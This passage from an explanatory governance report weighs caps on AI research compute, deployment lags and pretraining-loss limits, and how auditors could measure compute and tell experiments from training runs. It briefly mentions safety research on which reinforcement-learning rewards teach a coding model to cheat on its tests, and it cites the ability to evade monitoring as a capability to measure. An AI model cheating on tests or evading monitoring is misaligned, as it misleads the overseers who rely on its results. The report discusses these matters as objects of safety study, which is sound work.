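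Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies with compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exempt what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would consider dropping one or both exemptions if the boundaries prove too hard to apply.

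The definition of capabilities research is not expected to show accurately whether a piece of work will improve capabilities. Where there is doubt, it is meant to count harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up progress. For example, a team may be working for customers when it finds a way to run a model at half the cost, but the same method halves the cost of running the company's coding agents and of producing attempts for reinforcement learning. Because the definition favors over-counting, this work should probably count as capabilities research, even though most of the benefit may reach customers.

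If a cap counts harmless work as capabilities research, the company has to give up other research to make room for it. The same mistake in a disclosure just makes the company look a little worse than it is.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense arithmetically, because misclassifying 0.1% of a company's compute hardly changes its total. But "little compute" has to be judged for an activity as a whole, because a single small training run uses almost none, while all the sweeps in the ledger together use over a tenth of the developer's compute.

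Research that uses little compute can still contribute a great deal to progress, as several of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue did. A compute cap would do little to restrict such research, however "capabilities activities" are defined. The definition matters only for research that needs a lot of compute.

### Safety research that also improves models

Suppose a developer trains 200 copies of a coding model with different reinforcement learning rewards to find out which rewards teach it to cheat on its tests. The best version cheats less and programs better, because it solves problems it used to cheat on. Larsen and Dean would count all 200 runs, since the work has a positive effect on capabilities. Under a broader exemption for safety research, the developer could leave them out.

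The case for an exemption is that, without one, safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for a small allowance under a strict cap. The developer might drop the 200 runs in favour of ones that improve the model more. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risk from their compute accounting for a similar reason, but the 200 runs would not qualify because reducing risk is not their only purpose.

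Companies could also relabel capabilities research as exempt non-capabilities work. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities R&D grows from 4% of compute to 11%, while the capabilities total shrinks from 66% to 20%. If half of the 11% were actually capabilities research, the true total would be 25.5%, over a quarter more than the company reported. Before the change, the same mislabeling would have added two points to a total of 66%. Misclassification therefore distorts the reported total much more once a cap is in force. It is one of the forms of evasion that most worry Larsen and Dean, partly because it can happen without any intent to deceive.

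Lifland and colleagues doubt that a regulator could make this distinction, because they expect most research to mix safety and capabilities, and the company will always know more about it than the regulator. Their August 2026 proposal therefore relies on publication. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for private capabilities research. It would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from the transparent research. The company could still do capabilities research in the transparent part, but it would pay for all of the compute while its competitors shared the benefit.

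If companies have to publish too much, safety research may suffer, because they won't want to use their best production code in experiments their competitors can read. Lifland and colleagues would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. They would also start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

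Even then, Lifland and colleagues expect safety research to advance capabilities somewhat. In their modelling, they assume that the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of private research would, which doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. This treats a fifth of the safety compute as capabilities compute, a guess that nobody has yet tested. They also consider letting auditors estimate how much a company gains from its safety research and adjusting the minimum accordingly.

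Counting all R&D would be simpler because no one would have to determine what each experiment was for. If a rule required companies to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and didn't restrict the rest, all research would share the remaining 30%. The 200 runs would count toward that 30%, as would every other safety experiment. The company would still decide how much of its research compute to use for safety, and without a separate minimum it might choose very little.

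That rule would still need a definition of serving customers. An outside company could buy access to a model, generate training data with it, and sell the filtered results back to the developer. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

An economic model supports the view that the overlap between safety and capabilities research is a central difficulty. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. For the fixed shares Gan tested, committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

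Gan also challenges the idea that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. In his baseline, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance falls to 51% if safety research gets extra compute taken from customers, mostly early on. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by no more than one additional percentage point. With a starting risk of 25%, the chance falls to 14%. These starting risks are assumptions, and the regulator in the model may delay each new capability only up to a deadline, which limits how much benefit a long slowdown could show. Larsen and Dean's example does the opposite of what Gan tested, since customers get far more compute after the change.

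### Delays on using new models

Some alternatives restrict what companies do with new models, not how much research they do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a "waiting period" at the end of November 2026. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei also committed to an experimental 14-day wait.

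Lifland projects that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. All of these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

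He also looked at delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other R&D continued. The model projects that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks it slightly underestimates the effect. If the projection is even roughly right, delaying a large run achieves little when experiments continue as before.

In an earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the resulting build-up of unused improvements a "software overhang". The company keeps finding better methods during the delay and can apply them all at once when the run starts. Others may steal them in the meantime. These projections come from the group that advocates a cap, and they depend on its assumptions about how research works.

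*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and Dean, compares compute caps with waiting periods (lags) for new models. Under a nine-month lag, a company could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under a "freeze", it couldn't use any model above a fixed capability level. The post responds to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute. Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run. They think the difference is small enough that if one is much more feasible, advocates should support that one.

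The long-run effect of a lag is small if a company's new models barely help its researchers, and grows with how much each model speeds up work on the next. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect a lag to permit faster progress than their compute minimums while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are strong. They think even people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept a lag, since those people would expect it to slow progress very little.

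A lag doesn't require anyone to add up the compute used in experiments. A company could run as many sweeps as it liked, as long as only older models helped with them. But an auditor would still have to recognise AI research to tell whether a new model was assisting with it. Lifland argues that the auditor would also need to account for all the company's chips, because the company could otherwise run the new model on hidden ones.

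### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that doesn't involve experiments. In November 2026 he published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

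A loss limit avoids counting experiments. A company could try as many designs and discard as many runs as it wanted, as long as no model ended up below the permitted loss. Better methods would also not weaken the limit in the way they weaken a compute cap. A company that learned to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute would get to the limit sooner and more cheaply, but would still have to stop there.

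Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. Companies can also change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his essay. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

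The figures for OpenAI's models show how serious the omission is. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have let OpenAI run all the reinforcement learning experiments that separate o1 and o3 from GPT-4o.

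Each company measures loss with its own code, so one can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A limit that applied to all companies would need a shared test. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, which oaoage lists as overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these requires counting experiments, though the last would require examining closely how a company does its research.

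### The politics of a cap

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the options by how they might fare politically. Caps on research compute are "input limits", which reduce the resources that go into AI development. "Safety gates" make companies meet a standard before they continue, and "speed limits" allow only so much progress in a given time. Leicht thinks lasting success would take all three, one after another.

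Leicht thinks input limits have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to inference. Leicht notes, though, that such limits also seem fairly easy to game. A company's total compute is easy to measure, but the share used for capabilities is much harder to measure, as Westover and Sheffield's uncertainty about their own boundaries suggests.

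Leicht expects politicians to act once the speed of AI progress alarms them, whether or not a good mechanism is ready. If it isn't, he thinks they might shut down a laboratory or two, ban the release of new models, or order companies to use all their compute for customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest the last option as a stopgap for a temporary pause because it needs so little preparation. Such an order would end both experiments and safety research without anyone having to classify either.

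The usual objection to a cap is competition with China. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods. A one-year delay could therefore erase the lead if China didn't slow down as well. Parrack thinks the US could accept a cap anyway, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. American companies could match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He adds that failed training runs and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

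A company could also act alone, without waiting for a shared definition. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that announces a pause on its frontier training runs, or on those runs and all small-scale capabilities research. The company could define the pause by its existing teams and projects, which would be far easier than getting several companies to accept one rule. Irving proposes that the company work with others over time to strengthen its definition and make it compatible with theirs.

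## Can an auditor tell experiments from training runs and measure both?

An auditor can estimate how much computation a company's chips perform, usually to within a factor of two and sometimes much better. Finding out what the computation was for is harder. One large training run looks quite different from a hundred small experiments, even from outside the data centre. But a hyperparameter sweep for the next flagship model can look identical to one for a safety study, and an auditor would need the company's logs and code to tell them apart. A rule with few exceptions is therefore easier to audit than one with many.

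### Two ways of counting

The architecture-based method is the six-operations formula, with refinements for unusual designs. An auditor who knows the number of active parameters and training tokens can calculate the compute for each stage of training before the run begins. However, the method covers only the runs a developer reports. If the developer reports only its final run and omits 500 experiments, the formula gives the correct compute for that run but leaves out the compute used in the experiments.

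The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, peak speed and utilisation. The European Commission works through an example in its guidelines. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

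The other method makes this result doubtful. By the six-operations formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to use so much compute. The most for any other language model in the Commission's list is 36 trillion, which would put utilisation at about 16%. Either the chips ran at far below 50% utilisation, or much of their time went to something other than ordinary training passes.

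Utilisation is the weakest input for another reason. Developers often calculate it from the number of tokens their model processes per second:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second)

Putting this utilisation figure into the hardware formula cancels the chip terms and leaves six operations per parameter per token. The two methods then agree automatically, so their agreement doesn't verify either estimate. The auditor needs a utilisation figure from the hardware itself for an independent check.

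Erben and colleagues still prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. It measures everything the chips did, including failed experiments, but can't show how much compute went to any one technique. If several programs share a chip, nobody can divide the chip's utilisation reading among them.

### Sorting jobs or counting chips

Suppose a company has 20,000 H100s. For nine weeks, 16,384 of them train a 400-billion-parameter model while the other 3,616 run experiments. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 3.5 × 10²⁵ for the final run.

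If a cap covers only the final run, the auditor has to work out which chips did which work, and the company has a reason to describe borderline jobs as experiments. If the cap covers all research, the auditor doesn't need to tell experiments from the final run. The auditor mainly has to confirm that the company has 20,000 chips and no others, although a company that also serves customers would still have to separate that work from research.

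Erben and colleagues note that a developer might have to run counted and uncounted work on separate hardware, which could slow training. They therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques. But their own definition excludes discarded branches and reusable synthetic data, so it still requires developers to separate some counted work from uncounted work.

Lifland divides an audit into two tasks: checking that the chips the auditor can see did what the company claims, and checking that there are no other chips. A cap on all research makes the first task much easier, but the second is necessary under any rule.

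Several kinds of record can help with the inventory. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters from public announcements, chip makers' reports of big sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy tracking. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, an upper limit on the computing Meta could use them for in research. Cloud companies could also identify their largest customers to regulators, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help.

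An auditor could also check compute use against financial accounts. Anthropic's IPO filing splits compute costs between R&D and customers and describes about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call the filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances. They add that, as of early November, Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Audited spending could reveal a large amount of missing compute, but an auditor would need the prices in those contracts to convert dollars into chip-hours.

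### How much error can a cap tolerate?

Erben and colleagues compared the two counting methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ±0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods agreed to within a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. With a developer's complete records, the two estimates should agree more closely.

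A 1.4-fold difference between the two methods can decide whether a run is legal. If the architecture method gives 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10²⁶, only the first estimate puts the run under a cap of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would use the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Here it is 9.3 × 10²⁵, so the run would be legal. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the methods as evidence of non-compliance, which is far too loose for enforcing a cap.

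The Commission's 30% margin raises the same difficulty. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.29 × 10²⁶. Under a reporting threshold, one model would probably escape some duties, and the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, whereas under a cap the developer would have trained a model that the law prohibits.

A regulator could guard against this by capping reported totals at 7.7 × 10²⁵, since 30% above that is 10²⁶. But then a developer that measured its compute perfectly would lose 23% of its allowance. Subtracting each developer's own demonstrated margin of error would be fairer and would also reward careful measurement.

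A 30% overshoot is a smaller problem for safety than for enforcement. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, 30% more compute gives about the same gain as three months of improvements in methods. But a company facing a heavy fine would contest the assumptions behind any estimate that put it 10% over the limit.

Errors in the estimates for individual jobs partly cancel when they are added into a developer's total. If 100 jobs of equal size each have an independent error of about 30%, the error in their sum is only about 3%. A mistaken assumption about utilisation doesn't cancel, because it affects every job in the same direction. Utilisation also varies with the type of job. On the Perlmutter supercomputer, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found average readings of 47% to 48% in jobs with 33 to 512 chips,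 but medians of about 20% in larger jobs. Perlmutter is a shared scientific machine, where large jobs are probably less well tuned than a frontier company's final run, but the readings still show the danger of applying one utilisation figure to every job. A cap in chip-hours would not require a utilisation figure.

An auditor might also measure operations from outside. In a 2026 test, a researcher estimated the training FLOP of workloads on two linked Nvidia V100 chips from power draw, memory activity and traffic between the chips, without looking at the code. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two thirds of 88 small training workloads, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The best version had a median error of 10.4%, and a simpler one that used only power had 12.9%. The error was larger on workloads the researcher built to mislead the estimator.

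Half the errors were larger than the 10.4% median, but that median compares well with the Commission's margin. The test is weak evidence about messy research, though, because it included only workloads that kept both chips at least 80% busy, and experiments often leave chips idle. It also used just two V100s, which are several generations old, rather than a cluster of thousands of chips.

### What a sweep looks like

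A sweep and a large run leave different traces, because a large run is one computation spread over many chips, while a sweep is many independent computations.

| Evidence | One large run | A sweep of small models |
|---|---|---|
| Job size | Thousands of chips at once | Often one chip or one server per run |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Hours or days |
| Communication | Chips exchange updates at every step | None needed between runs |
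| Logs | One job, restarted from saved states | Many jobs with similar names |
| Code | One main configuration | The same code with a few settings changed |

Cloud companies already collect some of this evidence for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that a customer's use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough is itself evidence of a large training run.

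Auditors can also find sweeps in a cluster's logs. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) analysed two months of records from a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, and identified repetitive single-chip jobs partly by their nearly identical names. Seven of the 11 most active users the researchers interviewed said that such jobs, including hyperparameter tuning, made up over half of their work.

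Labels for how a job ended are less useful. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that on a cluster devoted to developing language models, failed jobs took only 0.3% of chip time, while jobs that users cancelled took the largest share. A researcher may cancel a job because it has gone wrong or because it has already produced a good enough model. An auditor who looked only for "failed" jobs would therefore miss most abandoned runs, but treating every cancelled job as abandoned might exclude successful ones.

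Physical measurements can separate broad types of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a classifier that used the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy, including for models it was not trained on. The data were 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Such measurements don't rely on the chip's own readings, which is valuable because current chips offer outsiders little telemetry they can trust, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

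Ablations and final runs are both training. Generating synthetic data and producing attempts for reinforcement learning are both inference, so in a power trace they would probably look like serving customers. Power traces could help enforce a ban on all training, but a cap that treats experiments differently from final runs needs more information.

Job size doesn't reliably distinguish experiments from final training runs either. A rehearsal run uses the same chips, code and data as the start of the final run and differs only in ending early. Most of Ai2's development runs for its earlier OLMo models were on models as large as its main releases. An auditor who saw such a run on its third day could hardly know whether it was an experiment. A developer that planned to continue only if the results were good might not know either.

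### Small jobs on scattered hardware

The twenty-run sweep of 1-billion-parameter models would be much harder to find than a 400-billion-parameter run, which uses 15,000 times as much compute. The sweep would take twenty A100s about eleven days. Those chips don't need fast links between them, so they could be in twenty different buildings, among thousands of others doing unrelated work. The large run needs some 16,000 newer chips working in sync, with enough power and cooling for an outsider to notice the site.

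Most jobs are small, but they use a minority of the compute. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster where 95% of jobs requested a single chip, although larger jobs took a disproportionate share of chip time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that over 90% of jobs on Meta's research clusters used less than one server, and that together they took under 10% of chip time. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on at least 17 servers were 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of the time.

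Auditors could save a lot of work by ignoring jobs below a minimum size. At Meta's clusters, they could skip jobs smaller than a server, which are nine in ten, and still cover over 90% of the chip time. On the SAKURAONE cluster, however, skipping jobs on fewer than 17 servers would miss 26.7% of the chip time.

Even a small percentage of a large company's compute is a lot. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a tenth of the chip time is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for a million experiments with 1-billion-parameter models. The omitted tenth would also be mostly short tests that researchers run to find better methods.

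Under a cap on all research, the auditor can measure the compute used by small jobs without inspecting them. Once the inventory is complete, the auditor subtracts large jobs, serving customers and idle time from total compute, and small jobs must account for the rest. If the cap has exemptions, somebody has to find out what the small jobs were for.

### Auditing a compute disclosure

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic system of logs and classification could withstand the pressure that a slowdown would put on companies to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The 6% figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a result from a real audit.

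The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two fifths more than a 15% cap allows. If it means 6% of the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%, which most regulators could probably accept.

Their proposed spot check would sample 30 non-capabilities projects. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, a random sample of that size, weighted by compute, would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. If all 30 projects were correctly classified, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than about a tenth of the category's compute was misclassified. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has slowed down, the category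 is 11% of all compute, so a tenth of it would be about 1% of the total.

That calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise capabilities research on sight, but a short description may not be enough to identify it. Lifland and colleagues therefore want auditors to have extensive access, like privileged employees, to check the claims against what they find inside the company. They think interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

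Rival countries would trust each other's auditors less than a company trusts an auditor it has hired. Lui writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) that checking whether training stays below a FLOP limit is arguably more technically demanding than checking that chips only run approved models. David (in Somerville), a non-expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) and concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would probably have to rely on inspectors, satellites and shutting down data centres.

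### Confidentiality, staff time and small developers

A company has to share more secrets if an auditor must sort experiments from training runs than if the auditor only measures total compute. The number of chips and their hours of use are only moderately sensitive. Model architecture and dataset size are more sensitive, and the code for unreleased experiments may be the most valuable thing an AI company owns. A cap on final runs alone could therefore be more intrusive to check than a cap on all research, because auditors might have to read the code of jobs that the company says don't count.

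The Commission has a legal duty to protect trade secrets it obtains through enforcement. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a technical alternative. Devices on the network would record evidence of each workload, and the company would keep the records. The auditor would receive only signed hashes, short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the original. The auditor could later pick records at random, which the company would have to enter into a secure system that checks them and reveals only an agreed result.

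Reviewing every job could take a lot of staff time. The Vector Institute's cluster ran 51,338 jobs in two months. At one minute per job, an auditor would need 856 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to review them. Software could group similar jobs so that people examined only a few from each group. A frontier company has far more jobs, and its methods keep changing. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

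Audits that use AI also need compute. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for $400,000 worth of AI tokens used in one METR investigation of a security incident. That is a trivial amount for a frontier company, but an auditor that depends on the company for such support is less independent. California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

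Even basic record-keeping could burden a university group, which may have no one to maintain utilisation logs or estimate compute for every student's project. The Commission chose training compute to test whether a model counts as general-purpose partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and said it would look for other criteria that smaller actors could check. After consultation, it raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP because its examples below that level were models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

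A regulator could exempt small organisations based on their total chip inventory rather than the size of each job. A department running 64 A100s all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.25% of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. The department could declare its chips once a year and keep no job records. A company with 100,000 chips would get no exemption, even for jobs as small as a student's.
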